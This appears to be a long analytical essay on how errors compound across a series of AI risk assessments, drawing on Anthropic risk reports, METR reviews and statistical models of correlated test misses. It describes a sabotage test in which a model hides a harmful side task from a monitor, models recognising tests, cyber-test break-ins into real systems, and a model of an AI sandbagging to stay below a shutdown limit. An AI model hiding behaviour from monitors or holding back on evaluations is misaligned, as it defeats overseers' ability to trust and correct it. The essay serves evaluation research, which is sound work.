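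Reusing a test unchanged also shows how a new model differs from an older one. SHADE-Arena asks a model to complete an innocent main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. Opus 4 did better overall than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, when both worked without extended thinking (a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first). With extended thinking on, Opus 4 couldn't avoid mentioning the side task, so it was much easier to catch than Sonnet 3.7. With a completely new test, Anthropic would have had to run the older model too to find this difference.

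### A verdict with conditions attached

Anthropic largely stopped gathering evidence for the pilot on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. It based the verdict on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

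Anthropic had new evidence for these claims, including three tests of sabotage skills and an audit of the model's behaviour, although it was not highly confident in its elicitation on the sabotage tests. Sonnet 3.7 had also not behaved very differently in use than in testing, which gave Anthropic some hope that Opus 4, which was trained similarly, wouldn't either.

To deal with the models that would follow, Anthropic added a scope of applicability, which sets out when the verdict extends to a later model. It listed thirteen claims that the verdict depends on and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each. They include:

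- a model whose reasoning has improved on Opus 4's by at least as much as leading models improved in three months of early 2025
- a model that fails less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests, apparently through real ability
- a fivefold increase in reinforcement-learning episodes, or pretraining gains worth a fivefold increase in computation
- a new reasoning method that keeps far more of the model's thinking out of readable text and performs at least about as well as Opus 4
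- use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing.

Nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs at least a partial repeat of the audit before wide use. The earlier verdict carries over to a new model without any testing only when the change is a small patch.

Anthropic measures the fivefold limit from the previous model that the report covers, so three successive fourfold increases would produce 64-fold growth without exceeding it. It measures the three-month limit from Opus 4, which prevents this kind of accumulation. If progress ran at twice the early-2025 rate, a developer would reach the three-month limit in about six weeks.

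By the time the report came out, the verdict no longer covered Anthropic's newest models. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. During the later stages of METR's review, Anthropic saw signs that both newer models could recognise when they were being tested, which could make the audit less trustworthy.

Conditions like these suit a developer that can change course because they link the verdict to changes in method as well as to test scores. Ordinary innovation would violate several of them. They offer much less protection against concealment, since the developer decides whether each condition still holds. METR agreed that the verdict extended to Opus 4.1, but it relied on private information about how the models differed. It also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers could tell which findings would change the conclusion if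 wrong.

### The same rating for a stronger model

The sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6 needed a new argument. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on this model and added its own evidence, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", the same rating as in the pilot.

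The rating stayed the same, but the evidence for it changed. In 2025 Anthropic relied partly on the model's weakness at long tasks. By February 2026 it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours. The rating therefore depended more on evidence that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals and couldn't deceive well enough to invalidate the tests. Much of this evidence was new and came from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's first supporting claim was about prior expectations, including experience with earlier models, and it again cited continuity with those models as a reason to trust its automated tests.

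Anthropic also carried over most of the threat model. Eight of the pilot's nine routes to catastrophe reappear in February under nearly the same headings. The missing one is a model leaking secrets to sabotage its developer. In the pilot, Anthropic had called leaks the least well-mitigated route and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. It had also called them the furthest removed from direct catastrophe, which may be why they no longer have their own heading.

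In August Anthropic rebuilt the argument around eight claims. Part of the third is that experience with its earlier models makes severe, unknown misalignment unlikely. Anthropic listed as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. This limitation matters for Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

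The rating nevertheless rose to "low". Anthropic attributed this mainly to disclosures outside the argument, such as the news that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to reflect uncertainty. Claude's critique of the draft, which Anthropic published with the report, mentioned that senior staff had argued on both sides.

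One of those break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic rated that model in February, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports this fourth incident, which the first search missed and which Anthropic found while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

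METR's review of the August misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), could not have uncovered an omission like this because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find faults in the reasoning but must assume the facts are correct.

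### When the verdict outlasts its evidence

METR was much more critical of the February section on automated research, concluding in its May 2026 review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

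The threat model also had a gap. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research, but METR objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. That acceleration could itself contribute to the danger.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though for other reasons. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. An assessor who starts from the February conclusion also needs METR's later evidence, because the reasons Anthropic gave at the time don't support it. The conclusion also doesn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had introduced by the time the review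 appeared.

METR published two versions of this review. It recommends that readers use the original, which covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Those changes evidently didn't settle the dispute, because the updated version repeats METR's criticism of the survey and of the missing acceleration scenario.

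### The safeguard that wasn't running

The clearest case of a false inherited claim concerns biological weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs meant to block answers that could help someone build such a weapon. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of AI helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It counted the classifiers among its protections, along with manual vetting of users exempt from them.

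In August Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had never run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even a less sophisticated person seeking weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

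A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers would have seen no alerts from these platforms even if someone had been misusing the models. Further tests of the models' biological abilities would not have revealed the error either, because it was in a claim about where the safeguard operated. Finding it required checking the safeguard separately on each route by which people could reach a model.

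Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything people typed during the affected period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, though it depends on the scan having flagged the right conversations.

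The disclosure led Anthropic to revise a past verdict as well as its current one. It now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It also concluded that other similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought. This second conclusion should be applied more widely than the first, because Anthropic made other claims about its safeguards in the same period and probably checked many of them in the same way.

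### When the threshold changes

An assessor can also make its verdicts hard to compare with earlier ones by changing what it looks for, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. The wording had already changed before that.

| Policy | What counts as reaching a threshold |
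|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate lower and higher thresholds |
| July 2026 | Models could replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or the rate of progress doubles with automation as a plausible cause |

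The threshold for automating jobs has become harder to reach. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work but not a senior colleague's would have crossed the lower threshold in 2025, but it wouldn't meet the replacement test of July 2026.

The bar for the pace of progress may instead have dropped. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had normally grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant roughly a thousandfold increase. In the 2026 policy's example, doubling the normal pace means only an 81-fold increase. A developer whose effective compute grew 200-fold in a year would fall short of the first figure but easily pass the second. The 81-fold figure is only an illustration, but the comparison shows how much the threshold depends on which period counts as normal.

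These changes make the series of verdicts hard to interpret, because each "not yet" is about something different. In 2025 Anthropic determined that Opus 4 had not crossed the automated-research threshold. In February 2026 it found Opus 4.6 far from fully automating research. By August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the question was whether progress had become twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said it had not, but was less confident than before.

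The newer question is better in some ways, because it covers the acceleration that METR had found missing in February and an outsider with access to the data can check it. METR did so for the August report in an 11-week investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

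By METR's estimates, it was a close question whether Anthropic had crossed the line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's broader best guess for October 2026 as a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3. By then Anthropic had finished training newer models, so the October estimate can't settle whether it had crossed the line in July. Anthropic also redacted much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of the causes, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on that part.

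Whether the threshold has been met could depend on its exact wording. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. A threshold that counts the total speed-up, with automation as a plausible cause, would then be met, but one that counts only AI's contribution would not.

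Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might provide significant uplift to such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding would have put the models very close to the threshold, and possibly over it.

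A developer can have good reasons to adopt a new definition, especially if the old one was vague or covered the wrong danger. An assessor can keep the series comparable by judging the new model against both definitions for at least one cycle, or by judging the previous model again under the new one. Anthropic has already revised an old verdict, after the classifier gap. The consequences of a crossing need the same care. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the February 2026 version, so "crossed" no longer calls for the same response as it did in 2025.

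### Layering

Intelligence analysts have had a similar problem. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the US Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence described "layering", in which analysts base an assessment mainly on earlier judgements without substantial new information. The committee accepted that this can be legitimate if analysts carry the accumulated uncertainty forward. It found that they had not done so in a few significant instances in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, so a judgement that was originally only probable could be treated as fact in the next one.

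The February verdict on biological weapons partly fits this pattern. Anthropic had reasonable grounds to think that its classifiers worked where they ran, but it treated them as if they ran everywhere that mattered. A dated list of claims carried over from earlier assessments, recording each claim's last test and any remaining doubt, would have made the missing check on where they ran easier to notice. Even an accurate list would not show how errors add up when several reassuring results depend on the same untested assumption.

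The comparison with Iraq has limits. Analysts in 2002 couldn't inspect the weapons programmes they were writing about, whereas Anthropic has access to its own models and safeguards and can retest an old claim whenever it chooses. It has also published corrections and outside criticism within months. The Iraq estimate described weapons that did not exist, while an outdated claim in a risk report is more likely to hide a real danger. And the Senate committee knew by 2004 that inspectors had found no stockpiles, but nobody yet has a comparable independent finding to check Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" against.

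## How errors build up over a series of assessments

Estimating the risk that remains after several reassuring results requires a model of how assessments miss dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a model in which assessors search for the highest level of danger a system can reach, using tests that sometimes miss capabilities the system has.

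### An imperfect search along one scale

The model puts dangerous capability on a single scale, from 0 (harmless) to some maximum. The system's true level on this scale is *y*, which nobody can observe directly. Assessors have tests for every level. A test for a level above *y* always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms, but a test for a level below *y* may miss the ability.

How often the tests detect danger depends on their sensitivity, *r*(*u*), which is the rate of detection per unit of the scale around level *u*. Because it is a rate, it can exceed 1. If sensitivity is 0.5 across a stretch one level long, the chance that every test in that stretch misses the danger is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. If sensitivity is 2, the chance is about 14%.

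The assessor's estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detected danger. For the estimate to come out no higher than some level *x*, every test between *x* and the true level has to miss. The probability of this, *F*(*x*), is:

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with *u* running from *x* to *y*

The integral adds up the sensitivity between *x* and *y*, and the exponential turns the total into a probability. The larger the total, the less likely such a low estimate is. The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of a miss at many levels, so the formula is right only if misses at different levels are independent.

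The detection probability is the chance that an assessment detects that capability has crossed a threshold. For a threshold *T* below the true level, it is 1 − *F*(*T*). Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level. Because the estimate is never too high in this model, bias is always an underestimate. Lag is how far capability rises past the threshold before a test detects the crossing, averaged over the crossings that are detected. If capability rises by one level per time step, the lag is the same number in levels and in steps.

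### What happens where the tests run out

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale of 10, a threshold at 5 and two test suites. Their results imply a sensitivity of about 2 for the stronger suite and 0.5 for the weaker one. They then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. In the last case, they also move the threshold above level 6, and their results imply that it is near 8. The table shows the chance that each suite has still missed the crossing when the system reaches level 10, and the average lag when the suite does detect the crossing.

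| Case | Stronger suite misses | Weaker suite misses | Lag, stronger | Lag, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sensitivity, threshold at 5 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% | Just under 0.5 | 1.27 |
| Sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6, threshold near 8 | Over 80% | Over 80% | About 1 | About 1 |

Even the weaker suite does well when it covers the scale evenly, because a system that keeps improving gives the tests repeated chances to detect it. If coverage stops at level 6, the weaker suite has only one level of decent testing in which to detect the crossing. When the threshold is near 8, the two suites perform equally badly because the stronger suite is better only below the threshold.

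The weaker suite's average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when its tests get worse. The average includes only detected crossings, and the suite now misses many that it would have detected late. An assessor who looked only at how quickly past crossings were detected could therefore mistake a deteriorating suite for an improving one.

The bias grows too. When sensitivity is the same at every level, the bias settles at about half a level for the stronger suite and two levels for the weaker one. With the gap above level 6, the formula gives average estimates of 6.4 for the stronger suite and 5.4 for the weaker one when the system's true level is 10. Concentrating the tests at the top of the scale instead gives almost no warning that a system is approaching the threshold. If sensitivity is 0.1 below level 6 and high above it, the average estimate for a system right at the threshold is only about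 1.1. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe levels.

They didn't fit the model to real tests. They considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, but concluded that sensitivities would be hard to infer from the pass rates evaluators report. The example therefore illustrates how errors behave, but its percentages don't describe any actual suite of tests.

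### What another round of testing adds

Bova and colleagues assume that a test that detected or missed a danger in one assessment will do the same in the next. So when the true level rises from 6 to 7, only the tests between 6 and 7 can add information. With a sensitivity of 0.5, there is a 61% chance that none of these tests detects anything and the estimate stays the same.

If the system hasn't improved, running the same suite again adds no information. One level past the threshold, the weaker suite misses the crossing 61% of the time, whether the assessor runs it once or five times. If the runs were independent, all five would miss only 8% of the time. New tests can help, and the model treats their results as independent of the old tests' results at the same capability level. This assumption favors assessors, who may write the new tests with the same threat model and elicitation methods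 as the old ones.

Bova and colleagues also describe an alternative rule, under which every test above the last estimate has a new chance of detecting the capability at each assessment. Suppose the weaker suite examines systems at levels 6, 7 and 8 in turn. The chance that it misses the crossing all three times is 22% under the main rule and 5% under the alternative. An assessor who finds no crossing in three assessments therefore needs to explain how much of the testing was new.

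Errors can also grow because assessors use old estimates to decide which levels to test next. Suppose a system's true level is 7, the estimate is 5, and the assessor builds tests only up to level 6. The next estimate can't be higher than 6. If the system improves by two levels before then, the shortfall grows from two levels to at least three, and the assessor will use that estimate to plan the following round.

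Competition makes this worse in one of the simulations by Bova and colleagues. Developers pay for good tests at first, then spend less on new ones as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests cover capability levels that systems haven't yet reached, so the estimates stay accurate until systems pass those levels. A large bias then appears just past the threshold. By then, assessors have little reason to expect the bias because their earlier estimates were accurate.

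### What three clean results are worth

The model gives the chance that assessors miss a crossing that has happened. Someone deciding whether to release a system needs the chance that a crossing has happened given that the assessors found nothing, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an assessor begins with a 20% probability that a system has crossed a threshold. Each assessment misses a crossing 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Three assessments come back clean. If the misses are independent, all three would miss a real crossing with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The probability that the system has crossed the threshold is then:

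(0.2 × 0.064) / (0.2 × 0.064 + 0.8) = 1.6%

Now suppose that one shared blind spot causes all the misses, perhaps because every assessment uses the same inadequate prompt. There is then a 40% chance that all three would miss a crossing together:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%

This is the probability that the first clean result would have given alone. The second and third add nothing.

Suppose that a system still below the threshold has a 10% chance of crossing it before the next assessment. The probability that the system has crossed the threshold then rises from 1.6% to 11.4% if misses are independent, and from 9.1% to 18.2% if they share a cause. Most of the forecast risk is new if misses are independent, but if they share a cause, half of it is risk that the earlier assessments failed to rule out. An assessor who starts the next cycle by treating the threshold as "not crossed"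 leaves that half out of the calculation, which is a case of layering.

Experts would have to guess most of the inputs to such a calculation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that numerical confidence is more useful for comparing "what if" cases than as a trusted absolute value. Here the useful comparison is between 1.6% and 9.1%, because both figures are based on the same test results and differ only in the assumption about the tests' errors.

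The value of a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, also depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this effect for a set of 520 prompts, treating the responses as roughly independent. If the acceptable rate of harmful responses is 0.5% and evaluators suspect that a model's rate is 1%, a clean test cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which would lower a 20% probability to 1.8%. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result lowers a 20% probability only to 16%, and it would take about 4,600 clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold. For the rarest harms, repeating a test of this size several times makes little difference, even if the errors are independent.

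### Why assessors miss the same things

Real assessments are likely to fall somewhere between full independence and one shared blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a model from reliability engineering that covers the middle ground. They apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems built from the same components, but the arithmetic works for any group of assessors with a common weakness. Let *γ* be the chance that a shared cause makes all of them miss a fault, and *q* the chance that each misses it for separate reasons when the shared cause is absent. The chance that *k* assessors all miss it is:

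*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *q*^*k*

Adding assessors shrinks the second term but does not change *γ*. If *γ* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.25, each assessor still misses 40% of crossings, as in the example above. Three clean results then reduce the 20% prior to 5.0%, and further clean results could not reduce it below 4.8%.

Errors that share a cause weaken good tests the most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something disables all of Bova and colleagues' stronger suite, such as a broken tool that the system needs for every task. With even sensitivity, that suite's chance of missing the crossing rises from under 0.01% to about 10%. The same risk only roughly doubles the weaker suite's chance of missing it, from 8% to 17%.

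Most of the evidence that separate efforts fail together comes from software. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI systems, from an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the gain in reliability that would have been possible if their errors were independent.

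These experiments show why separate teams aren't enough, because some cases are hard for everyone. A company's own staff, an outside evaluator and a government institute might all miss an ability that appears only with an unfamiliar kind of scaffolding, even if they share no code or data. The experiments don't measure how often capability assessors miss the same crossing.

An assessor can therefore gain more from a mediocre test with different weaknesses than from another good test of the same kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about safety techniques, and it also applies to tests. In the example with one shared blind spot, a fourth assessment of the same kind leaves the probability at 9.1%, while one that misses 60% of crossings for unrelated reasons lowers it to 5.7%.

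Very low estimates also have to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind them, as *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues about safety reports for particle-physics experiments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument for independence is worthless and the risk is still 20%. The estimate then rises from 1.6% to 2.5%, and more than a third of that 2.5% comes from the possible flaw in the argument.

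### New crossings between clean results

So far, the system could cross the threshold only before the first assessment or after the third. In practice, developers keep improving their systems throughout the series, and, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, assessors can't test constantly. The next table uses the same 20% prior but adds a 10% chance of a crossing in every interval between assessments. It shows the probability, immediately after the last assessment, that the system has crossed the threshold undetected, given that every assessment came back clean.

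In the middle column, each assessment independently misses 40% of existing crossings. In the right-hand column, there is a 40% chance that all the assessments share the same blind spot. Otherwise, they detect every crossing.

| Clean assessments in a row | Independent misses | One lasting blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 47.1% |

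If misses are independent, the probability that the system has crossed the threshold despite clean results levels off at 7.4%, because each clean result lowers it by only as much as the next interval raises it. The probability instead climbs towards 100% if the misses come from a lasting blind spot. The system had a 69% chance of crossing the threshold by the tenth assessment, and assessments without a blind spot would have detected the crossing. Ten clean results therefore raise the probability that the assessments have a blind spot from 40% to 68%.

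The steep rise depends on the blind spot lasting through all ten assessments, which is less likely if the assessor changes methods along the way. The rise also shows why a long clean record isn't a good reason to keep the same tests. If the developer has made substantial progress over the period, an assessor should ask when the tests ought to have found something.

### More than one kind of danger

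The single scale in Bova and colleagues' model is a strong simplification, because a system can be much better at cyberattack than at biology. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a similar simplification for general ability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the scores explained 71% of the variation on average.

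A single general score fits the results well, but Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues also note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A high general score is therefore a reason to test for biological or cyber danger, but it can't replace those tests.

The more scales an assessor uses, the more threshold crossings they can miss. If three capabilities each have an independent 10% chance of an undetected crossing, there is a 27% chance of at least one. Capabilities can also be more dangerous in combination. A system might be below the separate thresholds for long-term planning and deception, yet be dangerous because it has a good deal of both.

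### False alarms

If the tests never give false alarms, using the highest detected level as the estimate can make it too low but never too high. A single false alarm above the true level makes the estimate too high. If there are 20 tests above the true level and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. Under the persistence rule, no later assessment could then lower the estimate.

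Assessors therefore need a way to withdraw a false detection, but they can also use it to dismiss a real one. Bova and colleagues list the dismissal of real detections among the barriers to effective testing, especially when the assessor faces a tight deadline and spends the remaining time justifying the dismissal.

False alarms also make it harder to notice a change in the pace of AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and their method detected it within two to three months at moderate noise levels if all models sped up. But when nothing had changed, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would raise the probability of a doubling from 10% to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

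A complete absence of false alarms can be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows how unanimous evidence can weaken a conclusion when the whole procedure might be faulty. In its example of a police line-up, a 1% chance that the line-up is biased rules out 95% certainty of guilt, however many witnesses agree.

The same can happen with clean assessments. Suppose working assessments wrongly flag 20% of safe systems and miss 40% of dangerous ones, and there is a 5% chance that the whole series is broken and always comes back clean. If the prior probability of a crossing is 20%, it falls to 4.0% after five clean results, then rises to 7.6% after ten and 17% after twenty. Working assessments would almost certainly have raised a false alarm by then, so the unbroken run of clean results suggests that the series is broken.

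### Results that change on a second look

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a test result may change even when the model has not. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) warns that a single run can make a system look more reliable than it is. The same randomness can hide a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 97% chance of failing a single attempt, but only about a 5% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. In such cases, repeating an old test adds information, contrary to Bova and colleagues' main rule, but it does not correct for a faulty prompt or a missing tool.

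A developer that tests repeatedly can also stop when a result happens to look good. If each look at the data has a 5% chance of being wrongly reassuring, ten independent looks have about a 40% chance of including at least one that is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution to one version of this problem, an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The limit holds at every look simultaneously, with a confidence the developer chooses, so the developer can check it after each task and stop once it falls below, say, 1%.

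The guarantee covers one system, on tasks that represent its expected use or differ from it in a known way. It also requires a reliable way of recognising failures, at least in a sample of the outputs. These conditions are easier to meet for a coding assistant than for a biological threat, because an attacker's requests don't follow the usual pattern. The method corrects for checking one system many times, but the result doesn't carry over to a substantially changed model, which needs a new count.

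### A developer that reacts

In Bova and colleagues' basic model, the true level of dangerous capability rises regardless of the tests. The effect of dropping that assumption depends on why the developer changes course.

Ordinary innovation can make the true level jump. Suppose a new training method takes a system from level 4 to level 9 between two assessments. With an even sensitivity of 0.5, the next assessment has an 86% chance of detecting that the system has passed the threshold at 5, compared with 39% if it had only reached level 6. But when the assessment detects the jump to level 9, the system is already four levels past the threshold.

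When a developer responds to rules, progress may shift, even unintentionally, to areas where the tests are weak. A one-level rise escapes detection 14% of the time where sensitivity is 2, but 90% of the time where it is 0.1. Bova and colleagues warn that if developers train systems not to show the behaviours that tests flag, they may produce systems with similar abilities that are harder to detect. Sensitivity then depends on the developer's choices, a situation that inspection games model directly.

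Concealment by the developer or by the system itself can make many tests fail together. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which an AI system is initially as likely to be misaligned as not. If a misaligned system would misbehave on a random 1% of tasks, about a thousand clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can recognise tests and always behaves well in them, no number of clean results changes the odds. Trying harder to bring out the system's abilities may not help either. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that detecting this kind of concealment depends on which differences the evaluator can perceive, so assessors would do better to improve the evaluator.

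*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models how a system might hold back over a series of tests. In the model, a misaligned system performs 50 tasks and earns points for dangerous behaviour. If its total reaches a safety limit, the assessors shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise, they release it and it can act freely. Always choosing the most dangerous action would earn about 3,900 points. With a limit of 1,000, the system's best strategy is to choose that action for the first five to ten tasks and then mix in safer ones. Its total would then make it look at most about a quarter as dangerous as it is.

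The restraint depends on how close the system is to the limit, so it leaves a pattern in the order of the scores. Dyer and colleagues use this pattern to build a statistical test that distinguishes holding back from inability and doesn't require access to the system's internals. They tried the test only on simulated agents. It also requires the whole sequence of scores, so an assessor who keeps only the final verdict couldn't use it.

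## Evidence that repeated assessments fail to gather

Those calculations used an assumed chance that a test misses a dangerous capability. In practice, that chance depends on what evidence assessors can collect, and some evidence remains unavailable however often they repeat the assessment. Some gaps in the evidence make a system look less dangerous than it is, others make it look more dangerous, and a few only make the estimate less certain.

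### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a skilled person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated". Only five of the 228 tasks require 16 or more hours of human work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

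Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model has an even chance on each task, it will solve between one and four of them about 94% of the time, so an observed success rate of 20% or 80% would be unremarkable. METR runs each task six times, but the extra runs help less than one might expect because they often give the same result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

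The estimates for strong models are therefore very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On METR's fastest trend, time horizons would take about eleven months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. For the other tasks, it averages only the times of successful attempts.

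ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which on the fastest trend shifts the projected date of crossing a threshold by about 107 days. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a possibility the reanalysis couldn't test.

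Errors in the human times can be in either direction, so they mostly make the level of danger uncertain. The ceiling, however, hides only high values, so an assessor who reads "at least 16 hours" as "about 16 hours" will understate what the model can do.

METR has since published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are much harder to saturate, but people have to grade them, which makes each round slower and more dependent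 on the judges.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

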